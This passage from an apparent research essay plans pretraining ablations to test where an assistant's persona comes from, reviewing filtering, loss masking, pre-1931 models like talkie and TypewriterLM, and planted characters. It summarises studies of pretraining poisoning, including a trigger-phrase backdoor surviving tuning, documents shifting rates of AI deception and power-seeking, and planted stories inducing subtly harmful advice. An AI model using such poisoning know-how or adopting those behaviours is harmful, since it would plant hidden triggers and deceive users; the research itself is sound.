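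A better check is to have people label a random sample of the documents that remain after filtering. If they find no target text in n documents, the true share is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so finding none in 3,000 documents would put it below about 0.1%. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) used a similar check for a much narrower target. It removed questions whose subject contained a relative clause, about 0.22% of sentences, using rules that deliberately deleted too much, and then checked a random sample of the remaining text by hand.

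A team shouldn't assume that leaving dialogue in 0.1% of the corpus is harmless. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, including harmful chats between a user and an assistant. When the chats made up 0.1% of the data, three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after SFT and DPO, even though the chats were formatted differently from the later tuning data. An attack that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase persisted at only 0.001%. To rule out a leak that small, people would have to label about 300,000 documents and find them all clean, which is far too many to be practical. Ordinary leftover dialogue should have a weaker effect than text written to plant one particular behaviour, and the attack that tried to make models comply with harmful requests didn't persist.

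The largest leaks may come from data that developers add on purpose. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a family of open models, lists 17 billion tokens of instruction data and 1.26 billion tokens of Stack Exchange questions and answers in the pool for midtraining, the last stretch of pretraining. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a 100-billion-token midtraining mix for the next generation. FLAN, a collection of instruction data, makes up 5% of that mix, and Tulu 3 SFT, a set made for supervised fine-tuning, makes up 1.1%. At least eight sets of synthetic reasoning data add nearly 8% more. A base model trained on this mix has already had some of the tuning that the experiment is supposed to control. The same problem affects models from other developers who reuse the data, such as the one in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which was trained on the same mix.

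Older pretraining corpora can contain less instruction-tuning data. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that the developers of the February 2024 version of OLMo-7B did not intentionally include any in its pretraining. The corpus could still contain similar text, because web pages contain plenty of instructions and answers.

The corpus used by Tice and colleagues favours pages that look like an assistant's answers. It comes from *DataComp-LM* (2024), which used a classifier to select high-quality web pages. The classifier's examples of good text were synthetic instruction data and answers from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a classifier trained in the same way and suggested that it had learned to treat news articles and other text outside the question-and-answer format as poor quality. Experimenters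 who want to remove assistant-like text would do better to start from a corpus that wasn't filtered to favour it.

Leaks can also occur inside other documents. Tice and colleagues reproduce a midtraining document that contains a podcast transcript followed by a question about the episode and its answer. A single label for the whole document might well be "podcast", which would leave the question and answer undetected.

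Experimenters can also test the models themselves by measuring how well each base model predicts held-out examples of the deleted text, compared with related text they kept, as Rathi and Radford did with medical and biological papers. Another check is to remove any leftovers and train again, as *Non-instructional Fine-tuning* (2024) did with a tuning set that was supposed to contain no instructions. Deleting 7,000 suspect examples out of 80,000 changed the model's score on a conversation test from 7.29 to 7.31, so the leftovers had not produced the result. Repeating pretraining takes far more compute than repeating tuning, but a small model may be enough to show whether a leak matters.

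### The arms and their controls

Deleting the target text also removes facts, vocabulary and variety from the corpus, and the text that replaces it has its own effects. Each control in the table below either reproduces one of these side effects while keeping the target text, or puts the target text back.

| Arm | What the model reads | Why include it |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | The full corpus | Gives the baseline |
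| Single removals | No turn-taking, no assistant-like manner, or little persona-bearing text | Shows the effect of each kind of text |
| Combined removals | Two or all three kinds missing | Shows whether one kind can stand in for another |
| Random removal | An equal amount deleted at random, with the gap filled in the same way | Measures the effect of less variety and more repetition |
| Matched removal | An equal amount deleted from the same topics and of the same quality, but without the target property | Measures the effect of lost subject matter |
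| Restored | A removal arm that later receives the missing text | Tests whether the effect reverses |

The random control matters because removed text is usually replaced by repeating other text. Tice and colleagues replaced flagged documents with copies of randomly chosen remaining documents, so their filtered model saw 453.5 billion unique tokens in a 500-billion-token run. They did not train a model with the same repetition and the AI text left in. The filtered model averaged 48% on general tests and the unfiltered one 49%, which suggests that the repetition did little harm to its abilities.

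Matching on topic is necessary because assistant-like text is more common in some subjects than others. If a third of the question-and-answer pages are about programming, deleting the question-and-answer pages makes the model worse at programming, which the experimenters might mistake for a weaker assistant persona. With topic labels like those in *Organize the Web*, they could delete the same amount of programming text in other formats from the control arm. Matching on quality needs more care, because a quality score that rewards question-and-answer formatting would match the deleted pages with the most assistant-like pages left in the corpus. The control arm would then lose assistant-like text too.

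*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on toxic Reddit posts helps a model recognise toxicity. As a control, the researchers trained one model on only the non-toxic sentences from the same source. It recognised toxicity no better than before, so the benefit came from the toxic sentences rather than from Reddit text in general.

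In the restored arm, the experimenters have to decide when to put the removed text back. Text added late in training can affect a base model much more than the same text spread over the whole run, so the control arm that receives ordinary text must receive it at the same point.

In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) pretrained a small model only on dialogue, the reverse of removing dialogue from the corpus. The model did worse on most standard tests for small models but was very good at choosing the right continuation of a conversation, and DPO improved this further. The study shows what dialogue can teach a model, but not whether a model trained on plenty of other text needs dialogue to become an assistant.

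### Deleting text or masking its loss

Experimenters can also leave the text in the corpus and stop the model from learning to write it. During pretraining, each token normally adds to the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted it, and training reduces the total. Loss masking sets the contribution of chosen tokens to zero:

loss = −Σ mᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

where mᵢ is 0 for masked tokens and 1 for all others. The model still reads the masked tokens and can use them to predict what comes next, but training never rewards it for producing them.

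Wang and colleagues tested this on a partly trained OLMo model with 1 billion parameters. They inserted about 212 million tokens from toxic Reddit documents into its last 4 billion tokens of training, and repeated each version three times. Training normally on this text made the model write much more toxic text. Masking the toxic sentences avoided this and left the model better at recognising toxicity than normal training did. After supervised fine-tuning on 150,000 examples, masking also gave a better balance between avoiding toxic text and recognising it. Penalising the model for predicting toxic words made it worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts, so plain masking seems safer.

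In the pretraining ablation, masking separates knowing about a character from knowing how to write as one. In a corpus of help-forum threads, the experimenters could mask the loss on every helpful reply but still train on the questions and follow-ups. The model would still learn what helpful replies are like, because that helps it predict whether the next post says thank you. If it then became a normal assistant as easily as a model trained on the unaltered corpus, practice at writing the character would not explain the result. If only the model with the replies deleted struggled, it probably lacked knowledge of the character.

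Masking has to start at the beginning of pretraining. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) notes that skipping updates on chosen tokens during continued training wouldn't remove what the model had already learned from them. Training from scratch wasn't feasible for that study, so it replaced the tokens with random ones to make an existing model unlearn its in-context learning ability. Models trained with masking also learn from fewer tokens, so they need to be compared with a control that has the same number of tokens masked at random.

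Rathi and Radford compared three ways of removing medical text from the corpus: deleting whole documents, masking single tokens, and replacing those tokens with a placeholder. They tested models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Deleting documents left the largest model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. Using placeholders left it about as good as one trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Deleting documents is less thorough because medical phrases also appear in documents that are mostly about something else.

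The removal method also affected later tuning. Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary questions. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A team that deleted documents in one arm and masked tokens in another could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the missing text.

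### What happened when Tice and colleagues changed the AI text

Tice and colleagues presented the closest large example at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. Of the four main arms, one used unfiltered data, one used filtered data, and two added synthetic documents about AI systems, which behaved badly in one arm and well in the other.

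The test had 2,671 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. Tice and colleagues had written the documents around these questions, so they also used a second set of 1,503 questions with no matching documents. Before tuning, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action on 40% of the second set, and the filtered model on 22%. The rate was 6% with positive documents, so the effect of these documents carried over to new situations. With negative documents it was 40%, the same as for the unfiltered model, although they had raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the first set.

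Tice and colleagues also trained arms that received about 500 million tokens of synthetic text late, either during midtraining or in a short extra stage after it. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the first set of questions for every arm, before and after the same SFT and DPO. The last column gives the results with an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Arm | Synthetic text added | Before tuning | After tuning | After tuning, with instruction |
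|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 45 | 35 | 34 |
| Filtered | None | 31 | 31 | 28 |
| Unfiltered, negative | Throughout | 51 | 27 | 21 |
| Unfiltered, negative | Midtraining only | 67 | 45 | 42 |
| Unfiltered, negative | After midtraining | 74 | 46 | 43 |
| Unfiltered, positive | Throughout | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| Unfiltered, positive | Midtraining only | 6 | 24 | 14 |
| Unfiltered, positive | After midtraining | 1 | 15 | 9 |
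| Filtered, positive | Throughout | 4 | 16 | 7 |
| Filtered, positive | Midtraining only | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| Filtered, positive | After midtraining | 3 | 12 | 12 |

Tuning made most of the arms more alike. The arms chose the misaligned action between 1% and 74% of the time before tuning and between 12% and 46% afterwards, and every arm with positive text got worse. Even when instructed to behave well, five of those six arms chose the misaligned action more often than before tuning, and the sixth stayed at 9%. Tice and colleagues suggest that the positive arms got worse because the safety examples in the tuning data concerned misuse by users, while the test concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI.

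The filtered arm is the closest to a pretraining ablation. Its advantage over the unfiltered model was 14 points before tuning and 4 to 10 points afterwards, depending on the instruction given. The effect of removing text therefore outlasted tuning, but each arm had only one training run, so a 4-point gap could be chance.

Surprisingly, the model that read about badly behaved AIs throughout pretraining started out worse than the unfiltered model but finished better, choosing the misaligned action 27% of the time after tuning, against 35%. It also did better than the filtered model. The same thing happened on the questions without matching documents, where the rates after tuning were 19% for this model and 29% for the unfiltered one. But when the negative text was added late, the model stayed worse than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues think early exposure to bad behaviour may make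 that behaviour easier for tuning to target.

Two facts make this explanation less certain. The arm had already begun to improve before tuning. Its rate of misaligned choices fell substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the proportion of negative documents in its training data had not changed, and Tice and colleagues could not explain the drop. The arm also came from a separate pretraining run, whereas the late arms started from the same pretrained model as the unfiltered baseline.

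Of the models that Tice and colleagues trained, the unfiltered baseline had the strongest bias in how often it picked the first option. They asked every question in both orders, so a model that ignores the content and always picks the first option makes the misaligned choice 50% of the time. If the baseline did this on a fifth of the questions, those questions would add 10 points to its rate of misaligned choices. Some of its apparent misalignment could come from this bias, which would make the negative arm look better by comparison.

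Other results suggest that the documents had fairly narrow effects. Tice and colleagues added fiction with kindly AI characters, including classic novels rewritten to give the hero a steadfast AI companion. This fiction reduced misaligned choices much less than documents about the situations in the test did. On a personality questionnaire, the filtered base model gave answers close to chance, which suggests it had learned little about what AI systems are like. Tuning then removed most of the personality differences between the arms. This is some evidence against the idea that tuning selects a whole persona, because the broader traits should then have changed too.

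### Why bad text might help

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already found a similar reversal in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained Olmo models with 1 billion parameters on mixtures of a cleaned web corpus and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%. They kept the amount of clean text constant, so models with more 4chan text also trained for longer, with the total rising from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. They did two training runs for each mixture.

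The 4chan posts made the base models more toxic. On one set of prompts, the clean model had an average toxicity score of 41 out of 100, while the model with 10% 4chan text scored 50. Supervised fine-tuning lowered these scores to 39 and 38. After DPO, the clean model still scored 39, but the model with 4chan text scored 27. The benefit levelled off at about 10% to 15% 4chan text and had begun to shrink by 20%. The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a general collection, so the difference didn't depend on a tuning set made to remove toxicity.

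Li and colleagues attribute this to how the model represents toxicity. A network has fewer dimensions than concepts to store, so the directions for different concepts overlap, and a rare concept may have no clear direction of its own. They tested the idea with a tiny network storing 12 patterns in 4 dimensions. As they gave it more examples of a rare pattern, its direction overlapped less with the others. In the larger models, simple classifiers applied to the network's internal activity detected toxicity better if the model had been trained on 4chan text. The average gain was about one percentage point, but the classifiers became very accurate on more parts of the network.

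Earlier work supports the same conclusion. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering toxic text from two corpora made models less likely to produce toxicity but also worse at identifying it. Rathi and Radford's placeholder model seems to contradict this, because it became easier to control after its medical text was removed. They argue that a model can easily distinguish medical words it has never learned from ordinary ones, whereas toxic remarks mostly use words it has seen elsewhere. Personas are more like toxicity in this respect, since kind and cruel speakers use nearly all the same words.

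These findings rule out a naive version of selection, in which a character's share of the text alone determines how much of it remains in the assistant. If that version were right, adding bad characters should always make the tuned model worse. The Bayesian formula doesn't require this, because the result also depends on k, the evidence each preference pair supplies. A pair changes the odds only if the model predicts that the two characters would prefer different answers. If the training text contains few examples of a hostile character, the model may predict that character's preferences only roughly, so each pair provides little evidence.

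Suppose the clean model starts with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of a civil character over a hostile one, and each preference pair adds 0.01 bits of evidence for the civil character. The model trained with forum text starts at even odds, but each pair adds 0.05 bits because the model has learned the hostile character well. The two models reach equal odds after about 83 pairs. After 100, the odds are 20 to 1 for the clean model and 32 to 1 for the model trained with forum text. Which arm looks better depends on when the experimenters stop tuning, so they need to measure every arm at several points.

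This also weakens a prediction that assumed k was the same in every arm. With k fixed at 0.1 bits, cutting the helpful persona's prior odds a thousandfold raised the number of pairs needed from 166 to 266. If the deletion also made the model's idea of the helpful character less distinct, and k fell to 0.02 bits, the number would be 1,330. A large rise in the number of pairs needed is therefore more compatible with selection than it first appeared.

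That flexibility could make selection impossible to refute, because its supporters could explain any result by choosing a suitable k. To prevent this, the experimenters should estimate k for each base model before tuning. If the model trained on 4chan posts had no higher k than the clean model, this defence of selection would fail.

The elicitation account explains the same findings without assuming that the model learned characters. On this account, training on abuse teaches the model to recognise it, and tuning uses that skill. Li and colleagues' explanation is closer to this, since it concerns a concept rather than a speaker. To help decide between the two accounts, an experiment could include the 4chan posts in the model's input but mask their loss, so that the model isn't trained to predict them. If DPO made that model as civil as one trained to predict the posts, then the model would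 only need to recognise hostility, not to have learned to play a hostile character.

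## Models trained only on old books and newspapers

Text written before 1931 contains no chatbot answers, web forums or online customer service messages, so training a model only on such text excludes them without a classifier having to decide page by page what to delete. This also excludes nearly everything written about computers and antibiotics, but leaves in the governesses of novels and the writers of household manuals. Developers built these historical models mainly to study history, forecasting and generalisation, but have turned several into assistants.

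### talkie and its twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) pretrained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, drawn from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose that cutoff because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States. They also trained a second model with the same architecture and the same amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages.

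On average, talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, but leaving out questions nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models were similar on core language understanding and numeracy. This makes them a usable pair for studying tuning, since a large difference in general ability would have hidden any difference in character.

Ready-made tuning data would have taught talkie modern facts and modern ideas of how a chat assistant behaves, so Levine and colleagues built their own three-stage tuning process. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers drawn from old texts with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. An encyclopedia entry, for example, can serve as the answer to a question about its subject.

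Levine and colleagues then used online DPO, in which the model writes new responses during training and a judge's ratings of them determine the preference pairs. Talkie had to summarise documents, supply information or carry on a conversation, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge. On prompts kept out of training, the judge's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, the researchers had talkie converse with Claude Opus 4.6, selected the better conversations and fine-tuned talkie on them.

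A model trained only on old text can sound convincingly old. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) reproduces a model's advice that a gentleman calling on a lady should send up his card, talk for a few minutes and come back no more than once a fortnight in winter. But both the pretraining and tuning data included etiquette manuals, so the model was trained on this manner at both stages, and we can't tell from the answer which one produced it.

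The ratings are also hard to interpret. After fine-tuning on period text, talkie scored 2.0, and training on a modern model's preferences raised its score to 3.4. That model, Claude, also assigned the scores, so some of the gain may reflect its preferences.

### TypewriterLM

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to keep modern language out of the tuning too. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, repeating the corpus about 2.6 times. Almost 98% of the corpus is books from Harvard's libraries.

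For tuning, they required every word of a response to appear in the historical passage behind it, apart from a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". A program discarded responses that broke the rule, with some allowance for word endings and scanning errors. They made two tuning sets this way:

- The small set imitates LIMA, with 1,000 single questions and answers plus 30 longer conversations. Claude Opus wrote the questions to fit the period answers, and people reviewed them.
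- For the large set, Luo and colleagues trained their own base model to write questions, using the 1,000 pairs as examples. They then gave it period answers in bulk and had a language model filter the results, which left 287,860 pairs.

They fine-tuned one version of TypewriterLM on each set and compared both with other historical models. GPT-1900 has 3.29 billion parameters and learned from text up to 1900, but its tuning used answers that modern models had written freely. In one test, GPT-4o-mini chose the better of two answers to 376 open-ended prompts. Another test scored each model in four ways on 263 prompts with instructions that a program can check. The last column of the table gives the percentage of 576 events from before 1913 for which the model could supply correct information that was not in the question.

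| TypewriterLM version | Wins against GPT-1900 | Checkable instructions, compared with tuned talkie | Events known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Not tested | Not tested | 6.1% |
| Small set, 15 passes | 46.5% | Significantly worse on all four scores | 20.5% |
| Large set, 1 pass | 42.0% | No significant difference on three of four scores | 20.3% |

With 376 prompts, chance could move a win rate by about 5 percentage points either way. The version tuned on the small set was roughly level with GPT-1900, and the version tuned on the large set was probably a little worse. On checkable instructions, neither differed significantly from GPT-1900. The large set, with about 280 times as many examples, brought TypewriterLM closer to talkie at following exact instructions but did not improve its open-ended answers. GPT-1900 is a weak baseline, however, because it has less than half as many parameters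 as TypewriterLM.

The knowledge scores are more informative. After tuning on the small set, TypewriterLM could say something correct about roughly 118 of the 576 events, up from about 35. A thousand examples on assorted subjects can't have taught it many of those extra events. It had probably learned about them in pretraining, and tuning got it to answer the question instead of just continuing the text. The elicitation account predicts this result. The scores don't show whether the model also took on a character, since a knowledgeable character would give the same answers.

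For talkie, the same score rose from 8.8% to 53.3%. This rise is harder to attribute to elicitation alone, because talkie was tuned much more and its tuning data included encyclopedias.

### The helpers in old text

Both models show that a developer can make an assistant from a base model trained on essentially no modern assistant text. This rules out only the narrowest form of selection, in which the assistant must be a copy of some modern predecessor. Marks and colleagues do not claim that it must be, and old books contain many other characters that preference tuning could select.

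Those candidates are easy to find, as the 30 conversations in Luo and colleagues' small tuning set show. Half come from catechisms, which teach religious doctrine through questions and answers, and from exchanges in authors such as Lucian and Dickens. The other half come from Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament, for the years 1853 to 1864, and their assistant turns are the original speeches, word for word. Hansard alone supplies 193 million tokens, or 0.36%, of TypewriterLM's pretraining text. Zhang and colleagues' planted chats left traces that survived tuning even though their share was less than a third as large, but those chats had been written to plant a behaviour.

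Training on a historical corpus is therefore a good way to exclude modern assistants but a poor way to exclude an assistant-like manner. TypewriterLM's training data may have lost more dialogue than Luo and colleagues intended, because they removed scanning debris by deleting every paragraph shorter than 100 characters from the Harvard books. Short speeches in novels are usually separate paragraphs, so this rule probably deleted a lot of quick conversation. The model still learned to answer questions, which is weak evidence that it didn't need much of that kind of dialogue.

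Experimenters could go further by removing the catechisms, advice manuals and letters from a historical corpus and training again. Luo and colleagues have released their corpus along with the models. In *Introducing talkie*, Willison (2026) noted that talkie's models have an open licence and hoped that its training data would be released too.

Text from before 1931 cannot contain one kind of character, a language model talking about itself. English readers of the time knew robots from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, but not machines that explained the limits of their training. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) measured this kind of self-description in more recent models using the probability of sentences beginning "As an AI language model, I don't have". The probability stayed near zero throughout pretraining, both for a small model whose data predate ChatGPT and for a newer one trained on four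 trillion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning on 0.65 billion tokens then multiplied it by about 200.

The newer base model could already play a chatbot that denies having feelings when a story called for one, so tuning may only have made an available character the default, even though this looks like construction. That explanation would be much less plausible for talkie. If tuned talkie described itself as a language model, it would almost certainly have learned to do so from its tuning or from leaked text. According to Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, Duvenaud said that talkie is "basically" unaware that its knowledge stops where it does. This suggests that talkie learned rather little about what it is from its contact with Claude, though the evidence is a remark by one of its makers rather than a measurement.

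### Scanning errors, leaks and modern judges

All of talkie's text had to come from scanned paper, and scanning software makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same old works. With the same amount of computation, a model trained on text from conventional scanning software achieved 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Cleaning the text with simple rules raised this to about 70%. Newer scanning systems read the page more accurately but sometimes insert modern facts. If talkie needed more tuning than its twin, transcription errors alone could explain the difference.

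Later text has also leaked into both corpora. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie identified Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws, and the 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Luo and colleagues traced one of their leaks to library catalogues that date a journal by its first issue. The *Journal of the House of Representatives* began in 1789, so its recent volumes passed the filter, and an early version of TypewriterLM could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

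These leaks do more harm to forecasting research than to research on where an assistant's character comes from, because congressional journals contain no examples of chatbots. Tuned talkie showed knowledge of only 0.9% of the tested events from after its cutoff. But a test of events can't detect leaked manners or values, a limit Luo and colleagues acknowledge for social attitudes. A misdated collection of modern advice would affect research on character more than misdated treaties would.

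Using a modern AI as the judge is a bigger problem. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter talkie spoke in listicles, the numbered lists typical of web articles. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that feedback from a modern AI inevitably makes talkie behave anachronistically, and they hope to use historical base models as judges instead. Old manuals also contain numbered lists, so the model may have learned the format before preference tuning, but tuning made it use them habitually, as few speakers in its corpus would have done.

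Luo and colleagues' word rule guards against part of this. It controls vocabulary, but a response that uses only Victorian words can still have the order and tone of a chatbot's answer. Modern models also helped choose which responses to keep.

Training on old text also does not guarantee an old style. *Chronologic* (2026) tested how well models write in the style of a given decade. On this test, talkie did better than Qwen2.5 and an untuned GPT-4.1 but worse than GPT-5 models and a GPT-4.1 fine-tuned for the task. *Chronologic* notes that a model trained on nothing later than 1930 may still not learn how one decade differs from another, and that talkie's corpus probably has more text from the later decades. Experimenters who want to use period manners as an untrained trait should first check that the base model has them.

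### Tuning both twins identically

Levine and colleagues haven't published a comparison in which talkie and its twin receive the same tuning. The project's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, talkie-lm, lists a tuned talkie but only an untuned twin. Without a tuned twin, nobody can say whether a web-trained model would have scored higher than talkie's 3.4, or reached it with less training.

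If talkie's recipe were repeated on the twin, the two models would learn from different pairs, because in online DPO each model writes its own responses. Using a fixed set of pairs for both avoids this, provided that none of the prompts requires knowledge from after 1930.

The style of the tuning pairs also matters. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a multiple-choice test of common sense in the prose of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while the modern model Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. Tuning pairs in modern English could similarly favour the web twin, and period pairs could favour talkie. A fair experiment would tune separate copies of each twin on modern pairs and on the same pairs rewritten in period prose, producing four models.

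Suppose the preference pairs never show the assistant contradicting a user. If tuning selects a character the model already learned, the twin models should differ in how readily they contradict users, just as the helpful characters in their corpora do, whichever style of pairs the experimenters used. If tuning instead constructs the character, any difference should follow the tuning pairs or vary by chance.

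A difference between the twins could still have several causes. talkie-lm warns that their training texts differ in subject matter as well as date. Experimenters could test the main alternatives with smaller models, one pretrained on web text with artificial scanning errors and another on web pages chosen to match the old books' subjects.

The closest existing experiment seems to be a pair of coding models, *talkie-1930-coder* and *talkie-web-coder*, by the pseudonymous developer ricdomolm. The developer fine-tuned both with the same settings on the same 100,000 records of an AI agent working on software. On 446 real programming tasks, talkie-web-coder solved an average of 5.75% over three runs and talkie-1930-coder solved an average of 4.48% over five, a gap of about six tasks. Two of each model's runs solved 23 tasks apiece.

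The model came remarkably close despite having almost no exposure to computers. When Levine and colleagues gave historical models only a few example programs in the prompt, the models did far worse at Python than their web-trained counterparts. Heavy fine-tuning can apparently make up for most of a very large gap in pretraining, at least at this low level of performance. This supports the construction account for skills. But the developer used no preference tuning, did not measure character, and trained each model only once.

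The twin is easy to obtain. xiaoningwang has converted it to a standard format in *talkie-web-13b-base-hf*. The model was neither tuned nor trained on old text, though parts of that page wrongly describe it as both.

A better version of talkie may also become available. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues hoped to release a GPT-3-level model that summer, and estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text. In September their page still listed only the 13-billion-parameter model, which *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) described that month as one of the largest of its kind. No successor appears to have come out by early December.

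Much smaller historical models are cheap to make, but they may be too weak for this purpose. Constantin (2026), in *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, built one with 340 million parameters for about $80. In Luo and colleagues' test of historical events, a model of the same size gave a correct date and further correct details for only one of 492 events.

### Base models from before ChatGPT

An older proposal would apply modern tuning to a base model from before ChatGPT, such as BLOOM, an open model released in July 2022, so it would not require scanned books. The proposer suspected that current models had learned to misbehave partly from published accounts of AI misbehaviour. If so, a tuned BLOOM should be unusually bad at reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how its work is scored.

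This would remove less than talkie does, because BLOOM's training data came from the modern internet, including help forums and advice columns, but from before chatbot transcripts were common. Comparing BLOOM with a recent model would still be difficult because the two differ in many ways besides their dates. Another participant in the same discussion asked about training a series of base models on data that stops at different years.

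Luo and colleagues mention several families of models, built mainly for financial research, with yearly training-data cutoffs from 2000 to 2024 and up to 4 billion parameters. Experimenters could give identical preference tuning to the versions from 2018, 2021 and 2024. These are evenly spaced, but only the 2024 version's training data could include ChatGPT's output. If the 2018 and 2021 assistants were alike and the 2024 one differed, chatbot text would be the most likely explanation.

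## Adding known characters and styles

Experimenters can add a character to the pretraining data by writing its text themselves. They then know which traits the character has, how many documents show those traits and when the documents appear in pretraining. They can also give the character a habit found nowhere else in the corpus. If the tuned assistant shows that habit and the tuning data don't, the habit came from the added text. Adding a character also avoids two problems with filtering one out. A filter that deletes help-forum pages to remove patient explainers misses some of those pages, and it also removes the facts they contain, such as how printers work.

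Planting a character makes the experiment less realistic. A planted character can show that tuning is able to select a persona from pretraining, but the web doesn't contain millions of notes by one speaker, so an ordinary assistant may have become patient some other way. A language model also has to write most of the planted text, and its own style will affect every character it writes. If one model writes all the characters, that style is at least the same in every arm.

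Text added to the pretraining data can describe AI systems from outside, as Tice and colleagues' documents did, or it can be written in a character's own voice. Text in the character's voice tests selection more directly, because the model is trained to write as the character. It could also help show which kinds of training text form a model's personas, a question that *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* left for later work.

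### Three invented speakers

Suppose the experimenters invent three people and scatter their letters, forum posts and interviews through a corpus. Nora and Ruth are both patient, accurate explainers. Gus knows just as much but is curt and belittles people who ask him questions. When someone asks how to get across town, Nora recommends walking, Ruth driving and Gus cycling. Nora admits a mistake as soon as anyone points it out, while Ruth argues. The experimenters then tune every arm on the same preference pairs, all about cooking and code. The pairs reward patient explanation and never involve travel or mistakes.

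In one arm, Nora supplies 45% of the planted text, Ruth 5% and Gus 50%. If we ignore everyone else in the corpus, the model should recommend walking 45% of the time, driving 5% and cycling 50% before tuning. The pairs are strong evidence against Gus but don't distinguish Nora from Ruth. So if tuning selects a character, the assistant should recommend walking 90% of the time and driving 10%, and stop recommending cycling. If tuning brings out only skills and formats, the three rates should not change. Construction predicts no particular relation between the rates and the planted shares.

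Other arms change the characters' shares of the text. With Nora at 5% and Ruth at 45%, the selection hypothesis predicts that the assistant will recommend driving 90% of the time. A more informative arm separates the effect of who recommends something from the effect of how often it appears in the text. It keeps the original shares but swaps Nora's and Gus's travel habits. Walking then appears slightly more often than before, because Gus has more text than Nora, but the hypothesis predicts that the tuned assistant will never recommend it.

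An arm in which Nora and Ruth have equal shares would show whether tuning selects whole personas or fragments. In each conversation, the experimenters would ask about travel and point out a mistake. If the assistant plays a whole character, walking should always go with admitting the mistake, and driving with arguing. If tuning picks up each trait separately, half of the conversations should mix the two characters.

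In a real corpus, Nora and Ruth would be two patient explainers among millions, most with no fixed view on travel. If the pair made up 1% of the text from patient explainers, the tuned assistant might show one of their habits in only 1% of conversations. In the first arm, 10,000 conversations would then produce about 90 of Nora's recommendations and 10 of Ruth's, enough to measure the ratio that selection predicts. The experimenters could also give both women the same turn of phrase and use it in the tuning answers, which would raise the weight of both without favouring either.

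### Characters planted by fine-tuning

Nobody appears to have run this design in pretraining. *Story Imprinting* (2026) comes close, but it planted its characters by fine-tuning, mostly in models that were already assistants. In one experiment's stories, helpful characters began talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters began talking about crows. After training, the assistant talked about bees more often than crows in ordinary chats, but about crows more often than bees when a system prompt told it to be unhelpful and dismissive. The same pattern appeared in base models fine-tuned on the stories, with a few example exchanges in the prompt to set the persona.

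In another experiment, just 100 of the 6,000 training stories showed a helpful person who gave subtly harmful advice after being insulted. GPT-4.1 trained on this set gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. When it was trained only on harmless stories, the rate with a rude user was 0.9%.

Traits could also transfer without any example of the behaviour. In some stories, a helper's body language suggested a dislike of spreadsheets, but the helper still gave good advice about them and never complained. The model trained on these stories became less likely to choose a spreadsheet task when offered an alternative.

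*Story Imprinting* suggests that its results may conflict with the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, because the stories contain no AI characters. The conflict seems mild, since a model that learns something new about helpful people may well apply it to an assistant that resembles them. The results do count against a stricter version in which tuning selects a single finished character, because another character's habit then shouldn't spread to the assistant. A larger limitation is that these models already had an assistant character when they were trained on the stories, whereas a model would learn Nora and Ruth before the assistant existed.

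In a smaller earlier experiment, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that "Alice" answers in capital letters and "Bob" in Spanish. It then fine-tuned the model on answers in capitalised Spanish, with a prompt naming one of the two. Naming Bob should let the model attribute the Spanish to Bob, and so learn less of a general habit of answering in Spanish. Both names shifted what the model learned in the expected direction, but only Bob's worked about as well as a prompt that asked for the trait outright. The two planted characters were evidently not equally effective, so experimenters should check that the base model plays Nora and Ruth equally well before any preference tuning.

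### One persona in a tenth of the documents

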